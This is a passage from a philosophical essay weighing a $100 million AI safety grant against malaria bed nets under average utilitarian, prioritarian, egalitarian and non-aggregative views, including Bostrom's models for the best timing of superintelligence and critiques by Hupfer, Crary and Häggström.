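The last column assumes, as before, that each child saved by a net gains 31% of a very good life. An average utilitarian would see little difference between the grant and the nets if there were no unaffected beings, but would consider the grant far better with even the smaller of the two background populations.

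Average utilitarians could avoid this result by counting only beings that their choices might still affect, which would leave out past animals and distant civilisations. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better. It can also lead two people with the same theory and information to work against each other, because they live at different times and so average over different populations. Many wild animals will live over the next century in much the same numbers and conditions whatever a funder does, so the average would still include a large unaffected population.

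The direction of the result is less certain than its size. Tarsney and Thomas think that if small animals make up most of the unaffected population, its average welfare is probably close to zero and perhaps slightly negative, so good human lives count in favour of survival. If most of its members belong to advanced civilisations elsewhere, the average could be very high or very low. An average utilitarian who believes those civilisations are better off than humanity's descendants would ever be should regard human survival as a loss.

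## Whether the worst-off people alive today have the stronger call on the money

The prioritarian formula still gives extinction great weight because it counts a life that never begins as a loss from zero. Someone who speaks for the poorest people alive today can reject that step because a person who never exists is not badly off, unlike a three-year-old in the Congo who sleeps without a bed net. If AI safety succeeds, most of the future people in the longtermist sum will probably be far richer than that child. So a funder who pays for AI safety withholds help from the worst off for the sake of people who may never exist and who would be better off if they did.

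Giving priority to the worse off strengthens this objection if only people alive today count. Suppose the average victim of extinction is halfway through a life worth 100 points and loses the other 50, while a child saved by a net gains 31, as before. Nets then do 1.5 times as much good as the example grant if welfare is simply added up, and 4.4 times as much under the worked function from the previous section.

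### One grant and a lasting pattern

In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, the philosopher Elizabeth Hupfer develops this worry into the Far-Future Priority Objection. She argues that if funders repeatedly put the far future first, they will systematically neglect the people most in need today, particularly in low-income countries, and may move resources away from them on a large scale. She starts from Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, which puts AI safety so far ahead of bednets that a funder who cares about efficiency will choose AI safety every time.

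Longtermists usually reply that their projects do no serious harm in the short term. Hupfer compares such projects to a law that doesn't explicitly discriminate against Group X but gradually moves resources from it to a better-off Group Y. After ten years Group X is much worse off, which she thinks one could reasonably call serious harm. She then argues that a rule against harm doesn't solve the problem for longtermists. An absolute rule would undermine longtermism by forbidding repeated priority for the future, and a rule that high enough stakes can override would always be overridden by trillions of future lives.

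Even if it is never repeated, a $100 million grant to AI safety means 20,000 deaths that the same money could have prevented if spent on nets. If such grants are repeated, the same group loses every time. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, the example grant does 5,000 times as much good as nets. If returns diminish logarithmically, spending on AI safety would have to grow 5,000-fold, from $1 billion to $5 trillion, before nets became the better purchase. That is far beyond any philanthropic budget, so on this estimate a funder who counts every future life equally would keep choosing AI safety, which is the pattern Hupfer fears.

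Her comparison with the law is weaker. A government owes Group X fair treatment, but people disagree about how much a private donor owes the world's poor. The comparison also assumes that the money would otherwise have gone to Group X.

### Crary's critique of longtermism

In her 2023 essay *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the philosopher Alice Crary attacks longtermism more broadly, arguing that it diverts attention from present misery and leaves the economic arrangements that cause it unexamined. Her main example is climate change, which some longtermists rank below AI and engineered pathogens because it is less likely to end humanity. People are already dying from climate change, and she points out that the harm falls mostly on racialised and Indigenous groups whose vulnerability comes from past injustice.

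Crary also describes Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis, which argued that saving lives in rich countries was substantially more important for humanity's future than saving lives in poor ones, because people in rich countries are generally more innovative and productive. Beckstead later added a note saying that those lives are not intrinsically more valuable and that public health work should generally put worse-off countries first. His argument shows how ranking lives by their long-run effects can reverse the usual priority for the poor.

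But Crary's essay does not argue for bed nets, because she finds the same fault in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and from which longtermism grew. In her view, it measures wellbeing from a detached standpoint and so cannot recognise injustices that only history and politics explain. She also rejects the philosopher Peter Singer's suggestion that effective altruists return to fighting poverty, which he thinks is about as likely as anything else to improve the future and does good anyway. A funder who agreed with her would be more likely to support environmental and anti-racist movements than either of the two grants compared here.

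She objects to longtermist arithmetic on the grounds that it makes no sense to ask in the abstract whether adding happy people improves the world. If she is right, the 100 million future lives credited to the example grant no longer count in its favour, but the 8,200 living people still do. Her complaint about accountability applies to both the grant for nets and the grant for alignment research. Tax exemptions divert money that voters could otherwise have directed, and private foundations answer to almost nobody for how they use it.

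### Whether AI safety takes money from the poor

Crary asserts that money is being diverted and Hupfer predicts that it will be, but neither measures how much. Coefficient Giving funds both Resolution and the Congo nets, so its large AI programme has not driven malaria out of its budget, but that doesn't show how much more it would have spent on nets without that programme. Public funding for AI safety is probably less likely to displace spending on nets. The British alignment grants came from a science department, which would more likely have spent the money on other research.

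If only people alive today count, it matters how much of the grant's money would otherwise have bought nets. The example grant saves 8,200 lives in expectation, and nets save 20,000 for the same sum. If 30% of the money would otherwise have bought nets and the rest would have achieved little, nets save 6,000 fewer lives because of the grant, which is still less than the 8,200 it saves. The break-even share is 41%.

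This can defend the field as a whole, but it doesn't help a funder who has $100 million to give to either cause, because any money they give to AI safety can't also go to nets.

### What the worst off stand to lose from a catastrophe

An AI catastrophe would kill the poor along with everyone else, so AI safety work protects them too. But the grant protects them only in proportion to their share of the population. If one person in ten is very poor, about 820 of the 8,200 people the grant would save in expectation would be very poor, compared with nearly all of the 20,000 children saved by nets.

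A disaster short of extinction would probably hit the poor harder, since rich countries have better hospitals and would likely get vaccines first. Suppose the grant also cuts the risk of such a disaster by 2.4 in a million, as in the earlier example. Even if the disaster would kill every very poor person on Earth, this adds about 2,000 to the number of very poor people the grant saves. Nets would still save seven times the new total. If the grant reduced only extinction risk, it would have to cut that risk by 24 in a million to do as much for the very poor as nets do.

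A stronger reply is that the worst-off people may not have been born yet. The case for favouring today's worst-off, like discounting for growth, assumes that later generations will be richer, but under a permanent tyranny they might not be. As before, this supports funding a programme that makes such a regime less likely, but it doesn't support the example grant.

### Bostrom's case for not waiting too long

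People who are badly off also have an interest in how soon advanced AI arrives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people alive now count. He compares developing it to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics of AI development often do. The operation might kill the patient at once, but the disease will eventually kill them without it, and a successful operation would give them many more years in better health. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them.

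His first model compares launching immediately with never launching. People have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, or when *x* is below 97%. More generally, launching is better if

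*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) ÷ (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

where *m* is the annual death rate, *q* is the quality of life, and 0 and 1 mark life before and after launch. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

These limits say nothing about waiting for a safer system. Bostrom's second model lets safety research cut the risk by a fixed fraction each year, and the best wait is then

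*t* = (1 ÷ *r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls. If the formula gives a negative number, immediate launch is best.

Each year of waiting gives each person a one-in-40 chance of dying before the launch. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, it drops by five percentage points in the first year, and the best wait is about nine years. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting isn't worthwhile. If it falls by 90% a year, most of the danger is soon gone and the best wait is under two years.

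Bostrom then adds further assumptions. If quality of life stays the same, discounting future years by 3% a year lengthens the wait, because the long life to come is worth less. Assuming that life is better after launch shortens the wait, and assuming that each extra year adds less value than the last lengthens it again.

Bostrom's most detailed model separates the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability across most tasks, from a pause between building it and deploying it. He assumes that once researchers can study the real system, risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, by 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, AGI is five years away, the initial risk is 20%, and the best pause is about nine months. If people could also speed up development, the best plan would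 be to build AGI at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then take their time before deploying it.

The constant death rate overstates how many people would die during a short wait. If one in 40 people died each year, that would be about 205 million deaths, whereas Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million a year. The actual number is lower because most people with decades left are unlikely to die soon. When a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year, using the actual death rate in his formula lengthens the best wait from about eight months to about 11 years, or slightly less as the population ages. With 3% discounting and a doubling in quality of life, the best wait increases from zero to a little over two years.

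### Why the old, the sick and the poor might want an earlier launch

People with few years left are less able to wait for a safer system. When the initial risk is 50% and falls by a tenth a year, Bostrom's formula gives these results:

| Years a person can expect to live without superintelligence | Best wait for that person |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4 months |
| 40 | 9 years |
| 60 | 13 years |

People with a poor quality of life also have less to lose and more to gain from a launch. With the same risk and a 3% discount rate, the best delay before launch is nearly seven years for someone whose life would become twice as good, and about four years for someone whose life would become ten times as good. Bostrom concludes that giving priority to the worse off probably makes the best launch date earlier.

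Bostrom argues that people in rich countries have more years left on average than people in poor countries, even though poor countries have younger populations. Their younger populations are therefore not a reason to expect the poor to prefer a later date. The gap in remaining years is much narrower than the gap in life expectancy at birth, which can exceed 25 years.

The effect of age depends on who counts as worst off. If it is people with few years left, the old get extra weight and the launch should come sooner. If it is people who have not yet reached about 70, the young get extra weight, and the launch should come later because they have the most to lose if it fails. Bostrom rejects this second view, which he calls the "full cup", because he thinks it confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over,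 in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

The conclusion also depends on where a prioritarian applies the extra weight. Bostrom gives more weight to the interests of people who are badly off before the launch. Adler's version weights whole lives as they turn out, which favours caution. Suppose someone is halfway through a life worth 100 points, and a successful launch would raise the total to 1,800. The highest acceptable risk of death is 97% under a plain sum, 92% under a square root, and only 37% under the function in the worked example, where welfare far above 100 adds little and an early death takes away a lot.

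With the same function, a small child with 5 points so far could accept a 54% risk if the alternative were a life worth 36 points, but only a 15% risk if it were a life worth 100. So the poor still have more reason to gamble than the rich, though both have less reason than they would if the points were simply added up. The best date for everyone together could be earlier or later as a result.

Bostrom's models also assume that everyone receives the treatments. He acknowledges that citizens of the country that leads AI development might benefit more, but leaves the question aside. For someone who would otherwise live another 40 years, a 10% chance of receiving the treatments lowers the acceptable risk in his first model from 97% to 77%. A 1% chance lowers it to 25%, and no chance lowers it to zero. Children still die for lack of bed nets, so it isn't safe to assume that the poorest would get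 much of the benefit, even though they would share the risk.

### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom considers people's wellbeing and largely ignores what they want. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, and argues that people's wish to protect their grandchildren roughly cancels out their wish to save their grandparents. Häggström points out that this covers only people who already exist, and that many people also care about future generations.

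Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone launched superintelligence. Bostrom's surgery comparison makes the objection about consent hard to avoid, because surgeons normally ask the patient's permission. Some patients would want this operation and others would not, but all would have to undergo it. The old and the sick might have good reason to accept the risk for themselves, but that doesn't entitle them to impose it on children.

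The measure of risk also involves a hidden moral choice. Bostrom notes that his risk figure can stand for the expected share of people who die. Under his first model, a launch that was certain to kill 96% of humanity would then be justified, provided the survivors lived for 1,400 years. The model treats this the same as a 96% chance that everybody dies, although the two are very different for someone who cares about humanity's survival.

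Häggström also accuses Bostrom of making a vivid case for moving quickly while leaving himself able to say, if challenged, that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does state that restriction clearly, and says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. Häggström worries that policymakers will remember the surgery analogy but forget the restriction.

### Paying for safety and causing delay

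Bostrom argues against long delays, which gives funders a reason to pay for safety research that works quickly. The next table starts from a risk of 50% and includes 3% discounting, a doubling in quality of life and diminishing value from extra years. The risks come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the waits follow from them.

| Annual fall in risk from safety work | Best wait | Risk at launch |
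|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 years | 47.9% |
| 10% | 8 years | 20.6% |
| 50% | 3.6 years | 4.2% |
| 90% | 1.6 years | 1.3% |

Speeding up safety work from 10% to 50% a year cuts the remaining risk by four-fifths and brings the launch forward by more than four years. The old and the sick benefit from both changes. Safety testing also raises the expected value of the launch decision in all eight of Bostrom's scenarios. In one scenario, testing doubles the average wait to three years but lowers the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the wait by two years, but the risk rises slightly.

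But the prospect of very long lives doesn't make the example grant better than nets. If a launch comes soon, each of the 8,200 people the grant saves would gain about 1,400 years. A child kept alive by a net until the launch would gain as much if it succeeds. With an 80% chance of success, nets would give 16,000 children that long life. Counting only people alive today, the grant would do more good than nets only if the chance of success were below 41%.

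On the same view, a very short delay could cancel the grant's benefit. If a successful launch would prevent nearly all of the 170,000 deaths a day, postponing it by about 70 minutes would lose as many lives as the grant saves. A funder with Bostrom's assumptions should therefore look closely at any safety programme that slows AI development. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer using some of its lead to take extra precautions. He fears that a government moratorium or an international ban could drive work into secret military projects or become permanent, though he allows that campaigning for a pause might also bring more money to safety research.

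Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but including them changes the answer greatly. A year's delay would lose about 62 million lives. If each would have lasted 1,400 years, the loss equals about 1.1 billion lives of ordinary length. Using the restricted estimate of 100 trillion future lives, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about one in 90,000.

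Suppose again that the risk starts at 20% and that safety work cuts it by a tenth every year. The best wait is then about 70 years, compared with eight months on Bostrom's figures for people alive today. If other dangers carried a 10% risk of extinction per century and superintelligence would remove them, the best wait would be just under 30 years. The delay that would cancel the example grant's benefit also rises, from 70 minutes to about a month. But most people who are old or seriously ill today would die before a launch 30 or 70 years from now, so a funder who counts every future life equally must be willing to let them die without the treatments an earlier launch might have brought.

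## Equality of outcomes and equality of exposure to risk

Egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. They may see a strong reason to help a child without a bed net because her life is going so much worse than other people's, whereas prioritarians would help her because her life is going badly, however well others are doing. The two views differ sharply over extinction, because a world without people contains no inequality.

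### Whether more people means more inequality

Mogensen examines an argument that if people continue to be born, there will be more inequality, because some of them will be worse off than others through no fault of their own. As far as equality goes, it would therefore be best if nobody else were born.

The argument depends on how one compares inequality in populations of different sizes. One method is to add up the gaps in lifetime welfare between every pair of people. The Gini coefficient, familiar from income statistics, then scales that sum by the size and average welfare of the population:

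Gini coefficient = sum of gaps ÷ (number of people² × average welfare)

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius compared two people, one at welfare level 10 and one at 20, with a group of 1,000 people, one at 10 and 999 at 20.

| Measure | One person at 10, one at 20 | One person at 10, 999 at 20 | Better for equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of gaps | 10 | 9,990 | The pair |
| Gini coefficient | 0.167 | 0.0005 | The group of 1,000 |
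| Number of equal pairs | 0 | 498,501 | The group of 1,000 |

Both verdicts have some appeal. The large population seems worse because the person at 10 has 999 people ahead of her instead of one, but it seems better because almost everyone in it is equal.

The last row reflects Arrhenius's own view, positive egalitarianism, which holds that equality between two people is good and inequality is bad. On this view, the larger group is better whenever an equal pair adds more than about a fiftieth of the value that a one-point gap takes away. Counting equality as good helps less with real populations, since hardly any two people have exactly the same lifetime welfare. A positive egalitarian would have to count near-equality as good too.

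Parfit offered another solution by denying that adding someone with a life worth living makes inequality worse, even if that person is worse off than everyone else. If a gap between two people counts against an outcome only when both would also exist in the alternative, avoiding gaps between people who would never be born does not count in favour of extinction.

Mogensen nevertheless considers the argument's two assumptions about as credible as egalitarianism itself. These are that the gaps should be added up and that equal pairs should earn no credit. Including animals would probably strengthen the argument, because human extinction would also remove the gaps between people and animals, which may be far larger than the gaps among people. However, Mogensen finds it very hard to believe that gaps between people and animals matter morally.

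### How much welfare inequality can cancel

Egalitarians normally value welfare too, so an outcome can be worse for equality and still better overall. Suppose each point of inequality cancels one point of welfare. Arrhenius's pair has 30 points of welfare and 10 of inequality, for a net value of 20. Even on the measure that makes it look most unequal, the group of 1,000 has 19,990 points of welfare and 9,990 of inequality, for a net value of 10,000.

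This answer becomes harder to maintain as populations grow. Suppose inequality among ten billion people cancels a tenth of their total welfare. If 100 billion people had the same pattern of welfare, they would have ten times as much welfare but 100 times as much inequality, because the number of pairs of people grows with the square of the population. Inequality would then cancel all their welfare. With the 100 trillion people in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, it would outweigh welfare by 1,000 to one. Anyone who adds up the gaps between people and trades them against welfare at a fixed rate must eventually prefer a smaller population, however good people's lives are.

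A natural fix is to divide the sum of gaps by the number of people before subtracting it. A person's disadvantage then depends on the average gap between them and others, and doesn't grow just because there are more people to compare them with. The value of a population becomes its total welfare multiplied by one minus its Gini coefficient. If the future had a coefficient of 0.4, the example grant would make possible the equivalent of 60 million future lives rather than 100 million, which is still 3,000 times the number that nets would save.

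Whether equality counts heavily against survival therefore depends on a technical choice that few egalitarians have had reason to make. A funder who has no view on that choice can still reject the inference that an outcome is best overall because it is best for equality.

That reply is less secure if the value at stake is justice. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, note that some philosophers treat justice as only the absence of injustice. On that view, a duty to prevent injustice seems to give some reason to hasten extinction, which many people would take as a refutation. But if justice is a positive good that adds up across people, a large country is more just than a small one because more people live there. Welfare also cannot outweigh justice so easily. Mogensen points to John Rawls, who held that an injustice is tolerable only when it is needed to avoid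 a greater one. A better answer is that almost any way of hastening extinction would itself be a terrible injustice to people alive now.

Measures of inequality can also miss what is wrong with an AI-backed tyranny. If 1% of people are at a welfare level of 100 and everyone else is at 20, the Gini coefficient is only 0.04. A free world with half the people at 50 and half at 100 has a coefficient of 0.17, so it scores as much less equal. The tyranny's main faults are that most lives in it go badly and that a few people dominate the rest. Schmidt and Barrett describe relational egalitarianism, which objects to the domination itself and so gives a funder a reason to prevent tyranny that doesn't depend on adding up differences in welfare.

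### Equal exposure to danger

People can also care about how equally a risk is shared before anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose a dangerous job will kill one of two workers on average. The employer can assign it so that one worker certainly dies and the other is safe, or so that each runs an independent 50% risk. Many people would prefer that the workers share the danger.

In 1980 Ralph Keeney, in *Equity and Public Risk*, showed that this preference has a surprising consequence. Let *D*(1) be the badness of one death and *D*(2) the badness of two, with no deaths counting as zero. If the workers share the danger, there is a one-in-four chance that neither dies, a one-in-two chance that one dies, and a one-in-four chance that both do. Sharing is better than certain death for one if

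½ × *D*(1) + ¼ × *D*(2) < *D*(1)

Subtracting ½ × *D*(1) from both sides and multiplying by four gives

*D*(2) < 2 × *D*(1)

So two deaths in one event must be less than twice as bad as one death, whereas catastrophe aversion requires them to be more than twice as bad.

Taken literally, this could greatly reduce the weight of extinction. Rheinberger and Treich report an experiment on road safety in which people's choices implied that badness is proportional to the number of deaths raised to the power of 0.84, so two deaths are about 1.8 times as bad as one. If the same rule applied to 8.2 billion deaths, extinction would be only about 210 million times as bad as one death, and the example grant would be worth about 210 lives rather than 8,200. But the experiment concerned between one and six deaths a year, so it is no guide to how people would weigh billions.

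Keeney's proof also assumes that badness depends only on the number of deaths. Someone who wants the workers to share the danger may instead object to singling out one of them, and a count of deaths can't represent that objection. Exactly one worker dies whether the employer picks the victim in advance or a coin toss decides, so *D* assigns the same badness to both arrangements, even though the toss gives the workers an equal chance of survival.

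The obvious remedy is to value equal exposure separately. Keeney and Winkler's *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985) distinguishes equality of risk from equality in who eventually dies, and models both along with the loss of life. Suppose equal exposure is worth a tenth as much as preventing one death. Sharing the danger between the two workers is then better as long as two deaths are less than 2.4 times as bad as one. A moderately catastrophe-averse person can therefore prefer to share the danger without contradiction, though their aversion to catastrophe still counts against sharing it.

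In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues asked whether society should sacrifice one unidentified person to save 99 others, or let all 100 face independent risks of one in 100. Of 118 participants, 100 chose the sacrifice. When Keller and Sarin later repeated the question, 42 of 53 participants preferred the independent risks. Neither result is much evidence about preferences for equal exposure, because if nobody knows who will be sacrificed, each person may face a one-in-100 risk under both options.

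Another of Keller and Sarin's questions tests equal exposure more directly. A health officer has too little serum to protect 100 islanders fully. Equal doses would leave everyone with a 10% risk of death, while giving all the serum to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% risk and the 50 southerners with 15%. Either way, the expected number of deaths is ten. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, and people's choices closely matched their judgements about which option was fairer.

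Equal doses barely increase the risk of catastrophe, raising the standard deviation of the number of deaths only from 2.96 to 3. When the risks are independent and the group is large, Keeney's conflict exists but is tiny, and neither policy creates a realistic chance that everybody dies.

### When everyone shares the same fate

Extinction risk isn't independent across people, since the same event would kill everyone. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, extended Keeney's result to linked risks. For two people with risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, their calculation amounts to

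expected badness = (*p*₁ + *p*₂) × *D*(1) + *q* × (*D*(2) − 2 × *D*(1))

where *q* is the probability that both die. If each person's risk stays fixed, only *q* can change the result, and *q* rises as the risks become more closely linked. A catastrophe-averse person wants *q* to be low. Equality of exposure depends on *p*₁ and *p*₂ alone.

In one example, one person starts with a 50% risk of death and the other with an independent 25% risk. A new policy gives each a 37.5% risk, so the expected number of deaths stays at 0.75. Whether the policy makes it more likely that both die depends on how their risks are correlated under it.

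| Situation | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that one dies | Chance that both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, independent risks | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, slightly opposed | 37.5% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Equal risks, strongly opposed | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Equal risks, shared fate | 62.5% | 0% | 37.5% |

Two people's risks are opposed here when one person's death makes the other's less likely. Equalising risk can therefore make the outcome more catastrophic, less catastrophic or no different in that respect. Keeney's conflict between equalising risk and avoiding catastrophe always appears when the risks stay independent, and also when equalising them strengthens the link between them.

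Extinction corresponds to the last row. A grant that lowers everyone's risk doesn't have to make exposure less equal, so someone who values equal exposure can support it and still be catastrophe-averse.

The conflict returns if a project protects only some people. Suppose a funder builds a refuge for 10,000 people who could survive a pandemic that would kill everyone else. The refuge makes extinction less likely, but it protects only its occupants. A catastrophe-averse funder would have a reason to support it, while a funder who cared only about equal exposure would object. Bed nets make exposure more equal, because they protect children who face an unusually high risk of death. Equal exposure is therefore a reason to prefer nets to the example grant, which lowers everyone's risk by the same amount.

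### Rules that judge the final distribution

Rheinberger and Treich compare three situations to show how different moral rules treat linked fates. In the first, a coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die. In the second, it decides which of them dies. In the third, one particular person is certain to die. The expected number of deaths is one in every case.

| Rule | Ranking |
|---|---|
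| Adding up welfare | All three are equally good |
| Ex post prioritarianism | All three are equally good |
| Ex ante prioritarianism | The doomed person's situation is worst, and the other two are equally good |
| Fleurbaey's rule | Shared fate is best, and the other two are equally good |
| Bommier and Zuber's rule, in its catastrophe-averse form | Shared fate is worst, and the other two are equally good |

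The economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed valuing each possible outcome at the level of welfare that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averaging those values by probability. Suppose there are two people, living is worth 1, dying is worth 0, and we take the square root of each person's welfare to give priority to the worse off. If one person lives and the other dies, the average of the square roots is 0.5, which corresponds to a common level of 0.25. If there is an even chance that both live or both die, the expected value is 0.5. Fleurbaey's rule therefore ranks the shared fate higher, because neither person ends up worse off than the other.

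A preference for shared fates counts slightly against the example grant. On the earlier welfare figures for people alive today, nets do 1.5 times as much good as the grant on a plain sum. With a square root applied to each person's welfare, they do 3.1 times as much on an ex post prioritarian sum. On Fleurbaey's rule with the same square root, they do 3.7 times as much if everyone else would have a life worth 100. Most of the increase from 1.5 to 3.7 comes from giving priority to the child, and only a little comes from preferring shared fates.

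Bommier and Zuber (2008), in *Can preferences for catastrophe avoidance reconcile social discounting with intergenerational equity?*, use a rule that can favour either side. For two people with welfare levels *u*₁ and *u*₂, it gives

value of an outcome = (1 − (1 − *εu*₁) × (1 − *εu*₂)) ÷ *ε*

When *ε* is positive, a second survivor adds less value than the first. If *ε* is 0.5, an outcome with one survivor is worth 1 and an outcome with two is worth 1.5. An even chance that both live or both die is then worth 0.75, which is less than the value of one certain survivor. If *ε* is negative, the even chance is worth more than one certain survivor.

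Neither rule distinguishes a person who was certain to be harmed from one who was harmed by losing a coin toss, so neither gives weight to equal exposure to risk. Under both, whether a policy is worthwhile can also depend on the welfare of people it doesn't affect. Rheinberger and Treich add that such rules can recommend a policy that worsens everyone's prospects. A funder who wants a rule sensitive to catastrophe has to accept these drawbacks.

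However, a strong aversion to inequality doesn't always weaken the case for preventing catastrophes. Méjean, Pottier and colleagues (2023), in *Opposite ethical views converge under the threat of catastrophic climate change*, find that both very high and very low aversion to inequality support immediate climate action. People with little aversion to inequality will make sacrifices for descendants richer than themselves, while people with a strong aversion will worry that a disaster could make a later generation poor. The second reason applies less clearly to extinction, which leaves no later generation to be poor.

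### Who creates the risk and who bears it

Equal exposure is also not enough to make a risk fair. Keeney's companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), considered projects such as power plants, where a small group often bears the danger while others receive the benefit. AI development reverses the sizes of these groups, since a few companies and governments decide whether to build the most advanced systems and everyone would bear the risk of extinction. Comparing only people's chances of dying would not reveal any unfairness, because the developers would die too.

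Developers can impose a very large total cost on others even when each person's risk looks modest. If a new system carries a 0.1% risk of extinction and a statistical life is valued at $10 million, each American would need about $10,000 in compensation for the risk. Compensating all 340 million Americans would take $3.4 trillion, before counting any benefit they might get from the system, and paying them would still not mean they had consented.

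Schmidt and Barrett distinguish duties owed to particular people from general duties to make the world better. A developer that endangers people without an adequate reason wrongs them and may have to make amends itself. A philanthropist who pays for alignment research has usually not created the danger and doesn't owe anyone that payment. It therefore seems fair for developers to bear more of the cost of safety. This may be a reason to fund policy work that would make them do so, rather than research they would otherwise have paid for.

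Unfairness is a less clear reason for the philanthropist to prefer AI safety to nets. If we count only people alive now, each death from AI would have to be about 2.4 times as bad as a death from malaria for the example grant to match the nets. A funder might think it worse for people to die because someone recklessly endangered them. But a child who dies of malaria loses just as much, and some of the poverty that leaves her unprotected may also result from injustice.

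Schmidt and Barrett find it hard to see whom the present generation would treat unjustly by failing to bring future people into existence. But many philosophers think people have a duty not to create someone whose life will fall below a decent minimum or whose rights others will violate. On that view, a developer could wrong people living under a permanent AI tyranny even if they were born after it began. Fairness to future people therefore gives a clearer reason to prevent a miserable future than to prevent an empty one, as person-affecting views also do.

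### Whether inequality makes catastrophe more likely

Equality may also matter because of its effects. Schmidt and Juijn (2021), in *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, argue that reducing income inequality within rich countries would probably lower existential risk. They suggest several ways this could happen:

- Inequality increases rich countries' carbon emissions, and climate change could lead to conflict as well as doing direct harm.
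- Wealthy groups may gain control of public institutions and use them for short-term ends, while falling trust makes it harder to provide public goods such as disaster preparation.
- Inequality may increase political polarisation, which makes conflict and dangerous arms races more likely.
- More equal societies may encourage cooperation and concern for outsiders, which could help them develop the wisdom to manage technologies such as AI before those technologies become dangerous.

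Some of these links have evidence behind them, but it is mostly indirect. One study that Schmidt and Juijn cite found that more equal countries suffer fewer deaths in natural disasters, after allowing for differences in national income, but preparing well for floods is rather different from controlling a misaligned AI system. Another found that polarisation in the United States House of Representatives closely followed income inequality, with a correlation of up to 0.95 in some periods. Schmidt and Juijn warn that polarisation could cause inequality, or that something else could cause both.

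Schmidt and Juijn also consider reasons why reducing inequality might increase existential risk. Very rich donors pay for much of the research on existential risk, so a more equal society might have less of it. They reply that modest reductions in income inequality would still leave enough wealth for large donations. Equality might also speed up economic growth, which could bring dangerous technologies sooner. But growth could also pay for better protection, and they don't reach a firm view on which effect is larger.

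Schmidt and Juijn call their long-term argument somewhat speculative and their conclusion tentative. They reason that even weak evidence should shift an estimate a little, and that most of what they found points the same way. This supports a view about the direction of the effect but gives almost no indication of its size. They also don't ask whether reducing inequality is the best way to improve the future, or which policies would do it. Their short-term case is stronger because doubling a household's income from $10,000 to $20,000 raises life satisfaction about as much as doubling one from $80,000 to $160,000, at an eighth of the cost.

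Changing public institutions and social norms may also take too long if the greatest danger from AI comes soon. Even with enough time, a programme to reduce inequality would have to achieve a great deal to match the example grant. Suppose halving income inequality across all rich countries would remove a tenth of a 0.1% risk of extinction. A $100 million programme would then have to achieve one hundredth of that change, cutting inequality by roughly 0.5% across all those countries. A successful campaign for tax reform might achieve that cut in one country, but would be unlikely to in every rich country at once.

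## Comparing individual claims instead of adding them up

Most of the views so far allow a tiny benefit to enough people to outweigh a large benefit to one. Some philosophers reject this and would have a funder compare people's claims one at a time. A claim is a person's reason for being helped, and it is as strong as the difference the help would make to that person. On this view, even trillions of future people might not outweigh one child who needs a bed net.

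### The late train

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, imagines a bystander next to a lever that can stop a driverless train. If she pulls it, the passengers will be somewhat late. If she doesn't, the train will kill an unconscious man lying on the track. It seems wrong to let him die, however many passengers there are. But if a delay is one millionth as bad for a passenger as death is for him, adding up the harms favours letting him die once the train carries more than a million people.

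One reason not to add up the million delays is that they fall on separate people, each of whom is late only once. Another is respect for the man, because weighing his life against other people's lateness seems not to take seriously what he stands to lose. Curran allows that his death might be the better outcome overall, but thinks it would still be wrong to let it happen.

Fully non-aggregative theories never add claims together and generally favour whoever has the strongest one. Partially aggregative theories add up claims only when each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. They can favour saving ten people from paralysis over saving one from death, but they would not let one person die to spare passengers a delay, however many passengers there were.

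To decide which claims are strong enough, Curran uses a test based on the work of the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve. A weaker claim counts against a stronger one only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to bear that loss to spare the other person theirs. People may give their own interests some extra weight, but not so much that they may let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat, so no number of sore throats can outweigh a death.

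### Ten patients or a hundred million people

In Curran's main case, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for a treatment that will almost certainly save the lives of ten patients or fund AI security research that protects a country of 100 million people. The people in that country face a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal AI catastrophe, and the research would halve it. This would save 50 lives in expectation, five times as many as the treatment.

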